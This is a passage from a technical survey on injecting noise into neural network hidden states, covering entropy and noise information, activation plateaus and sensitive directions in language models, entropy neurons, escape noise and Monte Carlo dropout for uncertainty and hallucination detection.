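Some researchers use the variance of the predicted probabilities as a cheaper substitute. Smith and Gal suggest that this works because the variance is the leading term in an expansion of mutual information. However, their expansion replaces $\log p$ with $p - 1$, which is accurate only for probabilities close to one. For small noise the correct leading term is

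$$I(\varepsilon; y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\varepsilon,i})}{p_i}$$

The division by $p_i$ makes a large difference when the prediction is confident. Consider independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each logit. For $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the variances of the probabilities sum to 0.032, and the noise information is 0.058 nats. For $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the variances sum to 0.00024, and the noise information is 0.0049 nats. The summed variance is more than a hundred times as large for the first prediction, but the noise information is only about twelve times as large.

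### How entropy responds to changes in the logits

Noise information measures how much the noisy predictions differ from one another. We need the slope of the entropy with respect to the logits to tell whether each noisy prediction is more or less spread out than the clean one.

Raising logit $z_i$ changes $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and every other $p_j$ at the rate $-p_i p_j$. Multiplying each rate by the derivative of $-p_j \log p_j$, which is $-(\log p_j + 1)$, and adding up gives

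$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

The slope is negative if $p_i$ is greater than $e^{-H}$, which is about 0.45 in the three-class example. Raising the first logit therefore lowers the entropy, and raising either of the others increases it. *CE-GPPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, uses this gradient to predict how a training step will change a model's entropy. To first order, the change in entropy is minus the covariance between the log-probabilities and the logit changes, with each option weighted by its probability. Entropy falls if the step mostly raises the logits of options that were already likely.

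Noise with mean zero raises each logit as much as it lowers it, so the first-order changes average out and the second-order ones remain. For independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each logit, they are

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_\varepsilon)] - H(p) \;\approx\; \sigma^2 \sum_i p_i^2\,(\log p_i + H) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

When the hidden state is the vector of logits, the trace of $G$ is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, so the subtracted part is the noise information. The rest must then be the change in the entropy of the averaged prediction. It equals $\sigma^2$ times the covariance between $p_i$ and $\log p_i$, which can't be negative because $\log p_i$ increases with $p_i$.

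The averaged prediction has higher entropy because the softmax is curved. Averaging changes the probability of class $i$ by about $\sigma^2 p_i(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_i)$, which moves probability from the most likely classes to the less likely ones. With a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging changes $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to about $(0.672, 0.217, 0.111)$.

At that noise level, the second-order formulas give the following values in nats:

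| Clean prediction | Change in average entropy | Noise information | Change in entropy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.015 | 0.058 | +0.043 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | +0.017 | 0.005 | +0.022 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |

For the first row, numerical integration without the small-noise approximation shows that average entropy falls by about 0.02 nats and noise information is about 0.055, so the approximation is adequate here.

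Noise therefore doesn't have to raise the entropy of each prediction. A uniform prediction already has maximum entropy, so any noise that changes it must lower its entropy. A very confident prediction has little entropy to lose, so noise that weakens the leading class adds more entropy than equally strong noise in its favour removes. With two classes and small logit noise, the average entropy falls if the likelier class has a probability below about 0.82 and rises above that.

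The entropy of the averaged prediction always rose or stayed level in these examples because the noise was independent and equally strong on every logit. Other noise can lower it. Suppose the clean prediction is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ and a coin flip raises or lowers only the first logit by 1. The average probability of the first class is then 0.42, and the entropy of the averaged prediction falls from the clean value of 1.332 nats to 1.317. Noise can therefore raise or lower either entropy, and only noise information has a guaranteed sign.

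### Noise that passes through further layers

Noise in a middle layer has to pass through the layers above it before it reaches the logits. Their slopes turn independent noise into correlated logit noise, and their curvature shifts the average value of the logits. Let $K$ be the matrix of second derivatives of entropy with respect to the logits. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each coordinate of the hidden state,

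$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_\varepsilon)] - H(p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\Big[\mathrm{tr}(J^\top K J) - \sum_i p_i(\log p_i + H)\,\nabla^2 z_i\Big]$$

$J$ is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits, and $\nabla^2 z_i$ is the sum of the second derivatives of logit $i$ with respect to each coordinate of the hidden state. With $s_i = \log p_i + H$, the off-diagonal entries of $K$ are $p_i p_j(1 + s_i + s_j)$, and the diagonal entries are $p_i^2(1 + 2s_i) - p_i(1 + s_i)$.

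The curvature term can determine whether noise raises or lowers the average entropy. In the earlier example with probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the average entropy falls by 0.015 nats if the logits don't curve. If the first logit curves downwards with $\nabla^2 z_1 = -1$ and nothing else changes, the curvature adds 0.039 nats, so the average entropy rises by 0.024 nats. The curvature adds the same 0.039 nats to the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it does not affect noise information to leading order.

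Normalisation is a common source of curvature in language models. Suppose the model rescales the final hidden state to a fixed length and the logits are proportional to the result. In hundreds of dimensions, a random noise vector is almost perpendicular to the hidden state. If the noise is half as long as the hidden state, adding it makes the vector about 12% longer, and rescaling then shrinks the original component by about 11%. The gaps between the logits shrink by the same proportion on average, which pushes the entropy up even if the noise doesn't systematically favour any token.

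In a ReLU network, $\nabla^2 z_i$ is zero between the kinks, so the curvature of $z_i$ has an effect only if the noise pushes some units across a kink. The second-order formula no longer applies in that case.

### The entropy of the hidden states themselves

Independent Gaussian noise does always raise another entropy, which is easy to confuse with predictive entropy. Across many inputs, a hidden state takes many values, and these values have a distribution of their own. If its density is $f$, its *differential entropy* is $S = -\int f \log f$. De Bruijn's identity gives the rate at which Gaussian noise increases it. For a single coordinate $X$ and an independent standard Gaussian variable $Z$,

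$$\frac{d}{dt}\,S\big(X + \sqrt{t}\,Z\big) = \frac{1}{2}\int \frac{(f_t')^2}{f_t}\,dx$$

where $t$ is the variance of the added noise and $f_t$ is the density after adding it. The integral is the Fisher information of $f_t$, which is always positive.

Wang (2026), in *Finite-Temperature de Bruijn Identities*, gives the standard proof. Gaussian noise spreads out a density as heat spreads along a rod, so $\partial f_t/\partial t = \tfrac{1}{2} f_t''$. Substituting this into the derivative of the entropy and integrating by parts gives the right-hand side. *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities* (2007) explains the factor of one half as a second-order Taylor coefficient, since Fisher information is the second derivative of KL divergence. The half in the formula for noise information has the same origin. However, the Fisher information in de Bruijn's identity depends on how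 hidden states vary across inputs, whereas $G$, the Fisher information in the noise formula, depends on how the output varies around one hidden state.

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, integrate the identity to bound the entropy added by a finite amount of noise. Gaussian noise of variance $t$ adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + t\Phi)$ nats, where $\Phi$ is the Fisher information before the noise, and it adds exactly that much if $X$ is Gaussian. Suppose a hidden state has 768 independent Gaussian coordinates and we add Gaussian noise with a tenth of each coordinate's standard deviation. The differential entropy rises by $768 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log 1.01$, or about 3.8 nats. It would rise by the same amount even if the network's output did not depend on the hidden state.

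Differential entropy also depends on the units. Doubling every coordinate of a 768-dimensional hidden state adds $768 \log 2$, or about 532 nats, even if the next layer's weights compensate for it. In a toy experiment in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) shrank a noise-free hidden state, which made its entropy more and more negative. The training error stayed the same until the numbers became too small for the computer to represent accurately. When they added noise of a fixed size, shrinking the hidden state did increase the error, because the network could no longer distinguish states whose differences were small compared with the noise.

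### What "entropy change" means in NoisyNN

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *NoisyNN*, inject noise into the hidden states of image classifiers and call it "positive" or "harmful" according to an "entropy change". None of the four quantities above enters into this change. They start from the conditional entropy of the labels $Y$ given the hidden states $Z$, which is $H(Y, Z) - H(Z)$, and treat it as the difficulty of the task. After adding noise, they use $H(Y, Z + \varepsilon) - H(Z)$, which includes the noise in one term but not in the other. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. The difference between the two expressions is

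$$\Delta S = H(Y, Z) - H(Y, Z + \varepsilon)$$

$\Delta S$ is the change in the joint differential entropy of hidden states and labels over a set of images, and a positive value means that the entropy fell. Yu and colleagues calculate it by treating both hidden states and labels as Gaussian, although the labels are categories.

By this measure, independent Gaussian noise is always harmful, as expected from de Bruijn's identity. The noise that Yu and colleagues classify as positive is a linear transformation $Q$ that mixes each image's hidden state with those of other images, so it isn't random in the ordinary sense. Its entropy change is $-\log|\det(I + Q)|$. Suppose there are two images, and each hidden state is replaced with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other. The determinant is 0.5, so $\Delta S$ is 0.69 nats. But anyone who knows the mixing proportions can recover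 both original states by solving two linear equations, so the mixed states contain as much information about the labels as the originals. Under the usual definition of conditional entropy, the change would be zero.

The reported gain in accuracy from mixing is large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ResNet-50 classified 70.0% of images correctly without noise, 69.6% with Gaussian noise and 81.3% with mixing. The entropy argument does not explain this gain. Yu and colleagues also apply the noise at inference, so the classifier's prediction for one test image depends partly on other test images. If images processed together often belong to the same class, that alone could raise accuracy. Shuffling the test images, or classifying them one at a time, would show whether it does.

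### Noise as a training method

Researchers used noise to train networks that generalise better long before they used it to measure uncertainty. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that training with a small amount of input noise is approximately equivalent to training without noise but with a penalty on the slopes of the network's function.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise in hidden states. They added Gaussian noise to the input and to every hidden layer and averaged over it. The expected loss rises by

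$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J_k^\top F J_k\big)$$

plus a remainder that involves higher derivatives, where $k$ runs over the layers with noise. The matrix $F$ appears because it contains the second derivatives of the usual classification loss with respect to the logits, whatever the correct label is. Each term in the sum is therefore the small-noise formula for that layer's noise information. In effect, training with noise penalises a network for having high noise information on its training data.

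Camuto and colleagues compared the penalty with the remainder in 250 randomly initialised six-layer networks, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4. The penalty was larger in every case and remained so over the first 100 steps of training. Networks trained with the explicit penalty instead of noise reached a similar test loss. Noise also gave classifiers larger margins between classes and better calibration, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched their accuracy more closely.

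Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore have different noise information on the same photograph because one trained with noise. Dropout complicates the comparison further, since it is also a form of noise and many networks train with it. A threshold for "too uncertain" that works for one network may not work for another, even if both receive the same noise at the same layer.

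## Plateaus, sensitive directions and neurons that set confidence

For a small enough perturbation, the network's derivatives at the unperturbed hidden state predict how far the output will move. As the perturbation grows, the output of a trained language model often barely changes until the perturbation reaches a certain size, then changes abruptly and levels off again. Researchers call the flat region around a natural hidden state an *activation plateau*.

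### From one natural hidden state to another

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last token and recorded that token's hidden state after the first block, $A$ for the first prompt and $B$ for the second. They then ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the final hidden state moved, as a share of its movement at $\alpha = 1$.

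One pair of prompts described a house at the end of the street, with "was very" in one prompt and "was in" in the other. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, the curve for this pair was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. The curve was nearly straight for another pair, in which a dusty book gave off "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust".

Every such curve starts at 0 and ends at 1, so its average slope is 1. If it is flat at the start, it must be steeper than average later. The slope and the pullback Fisher metric $G$ at a natural hidden state therefore both underestimate the effect of a step that crosses the jump.

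Training produces the jumps. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The curves were nearly straight in randomly initialised models and grew steeper with training. Larger models had steeper curves than smaller ones. Two-dimensional slices through the space of hidden states showed a smooth gradient of outputs breaking up into patches of nearly constant output, which they call *stable regions*. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

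They suggest that the regions correspond to distinctions in meaning, but the prompts better fit a narrower description, that regions group hidden states that lead to similar next-token predictions. In one "dissimilar" pair, a woman picks up the phone to call "her" or "him". These words are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction was "mom" after one and a full stop after the other. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

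Stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear. Along the path from one prompt to another, hundreds or thousands of gating units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output usually jumped only once. So when one unit crosses a kink, an exact linear calculation no longer holds, but the output may not visibly change.

### How the layers build a plateau

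In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the same kind of curve through the layers of GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement made the flat parts flatter and the jump sharper. Such effects compound, so if each layer shrank a small deviation by 10% relative to the distance between the two endpoints, 30 layers would leave about 4% of it.

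A transformer block has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the *MLP*, transforms each position separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one of these parts at a time by fixing its output at its average over the whole interpolation. Freezing attention had little effect on the curves, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus. The slopes of the MLPs also peaked at the jump.

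LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalisation step, does not seem to be necessary, because the curves were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without it. However, that version started as an ordinary GPT-2 and had LayerNorm removed during fine-tuning, so its MLPs may now do some of what LayerNorm did.

### Natural and random starting points

In the experiments so far, the perturbation led to another natural hidden state. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, instead rotated hidden states towards random directions, keeping their length constant. In GPT-2 small, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves a hidden state by $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ times its length. There was no such plateau when they started from random vectors.

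The random starting points are an essential control because every KL curve starts out flat. If the divergence grew exactly quadratically and reached 1 nat at a perturbation length of 50, it would be only 0.04 nats at a length of 10, which looks like a plateau on a graph. The Euclidean distance between late hidden states is easier to read because it normally grows in proportion to the length of a small perturbation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) chose it over KL divergence in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* because KL plots tended to obscure the plateaus.

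They also tested artificial hidden states built from the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder. Plateaus were flatter around natural hidden states than around random or artificial ones, even when the artificial states matched natural ones in how common their features were and in the angles between those features. A network can therefore be more sensitive to noise at an artificial hidden state than at the natural one it replaces.

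### Sensitive directions and better controls

The size of a plateau depends on the direction of the perturbation. Heimersheim and Mendel found that a step from one natural hidden state towards another changed the output sooner than a step towards a random vector, even though the random vectors had the same mean and covariance as natural states. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the output changed most steeply at an average step length of about 21 towards natural states and 26 towards random vectors, compared with a typical hidden-state length of about 56.

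This looked like evidence that the network responds more strongly to meaningful directions, but the direction from the original state $h$ to a target $t$ contains $-h$. A step along it gives

$$h + \alpha(t - h) = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha t$$

so it removes part of the original state as well as adding part of the target. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two other states, $t_1 - t_2$. They perturbed the sixth layer of GPT-2 small at about 2 million tokens and measured the average KL divergence at lengths from 0 to 101. The average distance between two natural states at that layer is about 82.

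Directions that contained $-h$ had larger effects than those that did not. Without $-h$, natural directions had almost the same effect as random ones with matching covariance. A later note on Heimersheim and Mendel's post expresses less confidence in the original finding. Giglemiani and colleagues also used directions that contained $-h$, so their comparison has the same weakness.

Isotropic random vectors still had much weaker effects than random vectors with natural covariance. The quadratic formula gives a reason. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural hidden states and $D$ is their width, random steps of a small length $r$ produce an average divergence of roughly

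$$\tfrac{1}{2}r^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G)}{D} \;\text{ (isotropic)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}r^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)} \;\text{ (natural covariance)}$$

The covariance-matched steps have the larger effect if the output is most sensitive in directions where natural states vary most.

This choice of control changed the interpretation of an earlier result about sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders reconstruct hidden states with some error, and substituting the reconstruction for the original changes a model's predictions much more than moving the original an equal distance in an isotropic random direction. Some researchers took this as a sign that the errors were pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap, but it mostly disappeared at layer 6 when they used covariance-matched directions. The gap varied considerably across other layers, so covariance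 may not be the whole explanation.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original hidden state can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector, so there was never a strong reason to expect these errors to resemble isotropic noise.

The control also matters when testing whether a model uses an autoencoder's features. All the features that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic noise. Some had more effect than covariance-matched directions and others had less, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

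### Testing whether pure directions are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ask whether a model is more sensitive to candidate feature directions than to mixtures of them. Their main candidates are 33 *contrastive directions* for concepts such as gender and wealth and for natural and programming languages. Each is the average difference between hidden states for matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

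They rotate the hidden state $h$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a unit vector $u$ perpendicular to it:

$$h(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; h + \sin\alpha\,\|h\|\,u$$

The rotation keeps the hidden state's length the same. It shrinks the original component, but by the same factor for every direction, so it avoids the unfairness that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb activations at layer 2 and measure the response as the Euclidean distance this causes at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two maximum responses. They first tried one threshold for all pairs, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones crossed it at tiny angles.

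They then measure the angle for mixtures of two directions, $u = \cos\varphi\, u_1 + \sin\varphi\, u_2$. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the pure directions, they turn the angle $\alpha(\varphi)$ for each mixture into a point with coordinates

$$X = \cos\varphi\,\frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_1}, \qquad Y = \sin\varphi\,\frac{\sin\alpha(\varphi)}{\sin\alpha_2}$$

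and fit the curve $X^p + Y^p = 1$, a *superellipse*, to these points. With $p = 2$ it is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled distance as a pure direction. As $p$ increases, the curve bulges towards a square, and mixtures have to go further. In Gemma-2-9B, the fitted exponents were:

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|
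| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average differences between randomly paired natural states | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest natural variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The most informative control is the average difference between randomly paired states. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim construct it like a contrastive direction, but the paired prompts have no concept in common. For contrastive directions, the exponent also stayed above 2 in Qwen3, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi models, and when they measured KL divergence instead of Euclidean distance.

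The effect is consistent but small. At equal rescaled sensitivity, an even mixture has to go $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as far as a pure direction, which is only about 5% further when $p = 2.3$. In the limiting case of a square, the mixture would have to go 41% further.

A quadratic response can also produce a bulge of this size. Suppose the boundary in the rescaled coordinates $X$ and $Y$ is the tilted ellipse $X^2 + Y^2 + 2cXY = 1$, where $c$ describes how the effects of the two directions combine. If $c = -0.1$, an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same point as it would for a superellipse with $p = 2.36$. If $c = 0.1$, the matching exponent is 1.76. Repeating the measurement with one direction reversed would distinguish the two explanations, because the reversal changes the sign of $c$ but leaves a true superellipse unchanged. The control medians near 2 suggest that $c$ isn't generally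 biased towards one sign, though contrastive directions could be different.

### Error correction and its rivals

The exponent matters because of the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than a hidden state has dimensions. If so, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features needs some form of error correction to suppress this interference and preserve real signals.

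Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a perturbation $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions, the $w_i$ are their sensitivities and $F$ is a function of one number. With $p = 2$ the sum is a quadratic form, like $d^\top G d$. A quadratic form can't make every feature direction more sensitive than every mixture. If two perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4 and 1, an even mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5, more than the weaker feature. If both sensitivities are equal, so is that of every mixture. With $p = 4$ and equal sensitivities, an even mixture scores only half as much as either pure direction.

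Plateaus are compatible with $p = 2$, because the function $F$ can be flat at first and then rise steeply. Testing for an exponent above 2 requires comparing pure directions with mixtures. A higher exponent is consistent with the quadratic approximation for very small steps, because the exponent describes the boundary of the plateau, where the approximation need not hold.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a toy network that corrects errors and whose features are known. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from those features. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, it was 2.3 to 2.6. Contrastive directions only approximate a model's features, so the true exponent in language models may be higher than 2.3. However, the toy network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so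 its exact values may not carry over.

Error correction would explain why small perturbations fade, while larger ones take effect abruptly, and why pure directions take effect sooner than mixtures. But the plateaus may also arise because training makes a network robust around familiar hidden states, or because the network pushes states displaced by noise back towards the set of natural ones. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that their results didn't require superposition. A model that behaves correctly on ordinary text can't be very sensitive to the many small variations in it, and a model that reads information along particular directions will respond more to changes in those directions.

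A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Neurons that change entropy but not the ranking

Some parts of a language model change the spread of the output distribution while hardly affecting which token is most likely. The best-studied are *entropy neurons*. A neuron here is a single MLP unit that, when active, adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) traces the name to Gurnee and colleagues, who noticed these neurons' effect on entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) works out how the neurons produce this effect.

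Entropy neurons are in the last block, and their output vectors are long but have almost no direct effect on the differences between logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that these vectors lie almost entirely in an *effective null space* of the unembedding matrix, a small set of directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, this space spans about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.

The neurons act through LayerNorm, which divides the final hidden state by its standard deviation. Write the final hidden state as $s + aw$, where $w$ is the neuron's output vector, $a$ is its activation and $s$ is everything else. Suppose that $w$ is perpendicular to $s$ and that the unembedding matrix maps it to zero. Leaving aside constant offsets, adding $aw$ then divides every logit by

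$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2\|w\|^2}{\|s\|^2}}$$

Dividing all logits by a number $T$ greater than one is the same as raising the softmax *temperature*. The probabilities become more equal but keep their order. If $aw$ is three quarters as long as $s$, then $T = 1.25$, and the three-class example $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ becomes about $(0.63, 0.23, 0.13)$. The entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 nats.

The slope of $T$ with respect to $a$ is zero at $a = 0$, so $w$ is a null direction of $G$ when the neuron is inactive, even though a long step along $w$ raises the entropy. When the neuron is active, the slope is positive and $w$ is no longer a null direction.

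To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the replacement while holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it substantially reduced the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models. An attribution method that treats LayerNorm's divisor as constant would miss most of these neurons' effect.

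One neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active in repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped it from exceeding its usual activation on the second copy of a passage, the entropy fell by up to 70%. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from exact synthetic repetition and short natural repeats, so the neuron may behave differently when a model has to reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training.

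In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's variable divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned each model to recover its performance. In GPT-2 Medium, setting the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages changed the loss before the replacement but not after.

With a constant divisor, a last-block neuron can affect the output only through its direct contribution to the logits. For these neurons that contribution is nearly uniform, so the absence of an effect follows almost entirely from their weights. The change in the model's confidence is more informative. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats and it became overconfident, so fine-tuning had not fully replaced whatever had limited its confidence. Baroni and colleagues caution that the increase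 in overconfidence is large enough to suggest causes besides the loss of the entropy neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe *token frequency neurons*, which move the output probabilities towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. These neurons change the logits directly, so holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed doesn't cancel their effect. A perturbation can therefore change entropy in at least two ways without changing how much information the model has about the question.

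### Choosing a radius, a direction and a readout

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $D$ coordinates has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ in almost every draw, which is about $28\sigma$ in GPT-2 small. Nearly all the noisy hidden states therefore lie near the surface of a sphere. If a plateau ends at a length of 40 in most random directions, noise with $\sigma = 1$ will barely change the output, but noise with $\sigma = 2$ will push almost every run past the edge. Noise information can therefore rise from near zero to a high value over a narrow range of noise levels, and the level a researcher chooses can determine which inputs look uncertain.

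The right noise level also differs between models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers gave a model two sentences, added noise to its hidden states for one of them, and asked it which one they had perturbed. Each model had its own minimum noise level, below which the noise had no effect on its answers. With enough noise, every model reached around 80% accuracy or more.

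One alternative is to increase the noise until the prediction changes. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) do this for image classifiers in *APEX*, adding Gaussian noise after every activation function. Their *escape noise* is the lowest noise level at which no more than half of the noisy runs predict the original class. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, escape noise fell steadily as they randomised more of the training labels. In classifiers trained on two other image datasets, it was lower for photographs that other methods identify as atypical or memorised.

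Escape noise depends on more than how close an input is to a decision boundary. With two classes and logits that are linear in Gaussian noise, more than half of the runs keep the original class at any noise level, so the escape noise is infinite. A finite value requires either curvature or more than two classes.

The choice of perturbation direction depends on the claim being tested. A network that is stable under isotropic noise can still be sensitive along a feature direction. Showing that one direction is special requires comparing it with directions that have natural covariance, and these should include a $-h$ term only if the tested direction does. Reporting a perturbation's length relative to the typical distance between natural hidden states helps readers judge whether it is large.

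Different readouts can miss different effects. In the three-class example, raising the temperature to 1.25 moves the output by 0.010 nats of KL divergence, and raising the first logit by 0.3 moves it by 0.009. The first change raises the entropy by 0.10 nats, and the second lowers it by the same amount. Ren and colleagues record only the top class in each run, which would reveal neither change. Distances between late hidden states show plateaus clearly, but they can include changes that the unembedding discards.

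Very strong noise mostly reveals properties of the model instead of the input. Ren and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with noise after every layer. For a fixed draw of the noise, each hidden state is the sum of an input-independent part that grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$ and an input-dependent part that stays bounded. Dividing all the logits by $\sigma$ doesn't change which is largest, but it shrinks the input's contribution towards zero as $\sigma$ grows. At high enough noise, every photograph therefore produces the same distribution of predicted classes, and a score computed from that distribution can't identify the photographs the model is uncertain about.

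That distribution can still be useful for examining the model. Ren and colleagues tested classifiers with *backdoors*, which an attacker creates by adding training images that contain a trigger pattern and carry a chosen label. Under strong noise, backdoored classifiers predicted the attacker's class in the vast majority of runs, even without the trigger, while ordinary classifiers spread their predictions over many classes. Adding strong noise to the input image instead did not reveal the attacker's class in this way. In DeiT, a transformer-based image classifier, predictions concentrated only partly on the attacker's class, and did so less as the noise increased further.

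## What uncertainty scores based on perturbation measure

If a little noise inside a language model changes its answer to a question, many researchers take this as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Their argument has three premises:

1. The noise stands for other models, or other contexts, that are about as plausible as the actual one.
2. When predictions disagree under this noise, the cause is something the model has not learned.
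3. The amount of disagreement therefore predicts errors.

Researchers can test the claim about errors without settling the other two, and it could be true for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On hard mathematics problems, for example, small models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones, so a score that grows with length will predict errors there.

### Monte Carlo dropout

The best-known version of the argument is in Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). Dropout is normally used only during training. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the user leaves it on afterwards and runs the same input through the network many times, zeroing a different random set of activations each time. The user then averages the output distributions to get the prediction and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree.

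A Bayesian treatment needs the *posterior*, the probability of each setting of the parameters given the training data. If the randomly thinned networks were draws from the posterior, noise information would equal epistemic uncertainty. In the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani claim that a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions. This approximation can be poor because dropout training searches for the best match to the posterior only among distributions whose draws are the trained network with some units switched off. Even the best match may be far from the posterior.

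Ian Osband's 2016 workshop paper on "the dangers of dropout" raised the best-known objection: disagreement between dropout predictions need not shrink as training data accumulate. Suppose the correct output is $y = x$ plus some measurement noise, and a model predicts it as $wx$. Dropout sets the weight to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. The average squared error is then lowest at $w = 1/2$, so at $x = 1$ the prediction is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 such weights in parallel, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1. Both standard deviations stay the same when the training set grows from a thousand examples to a million, whereas the posterior's standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about 32.

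One reply is that users can fit the dropout rate to the data, so that it falls as data accumulate. This defends a modified method, but not the use of a fixed rate chosen because it worked best in training. Gal and Ghahramani also reported considerably better predictive likelihood and lower error than the best existing methods. Those results show that averaging over thinned networks is useful, but it could be useful even if the networks were a poor sample from the posterior.

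### Noise as a set of alternative models

Many popular language models don't include dropout, so Monte Carlo dropout doesn't transfer to them directly. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, add noise to the hidden states instead. They want to detect *hallucinations*, which are plausible but incorrect answers. Adding a constant vector to an MLP's activations has roughly the same effect as changing its bias terms, so they treat each noise vector as a different model. Their procedure is:

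1. Draw a noise vector with entries spread uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\alpha$.
2. Generate an answer by ordinary random sampling, adding this vector to the MLP activations in the chosen layers at every token.
3. Repeat with new noise until there are, say, ten answers.
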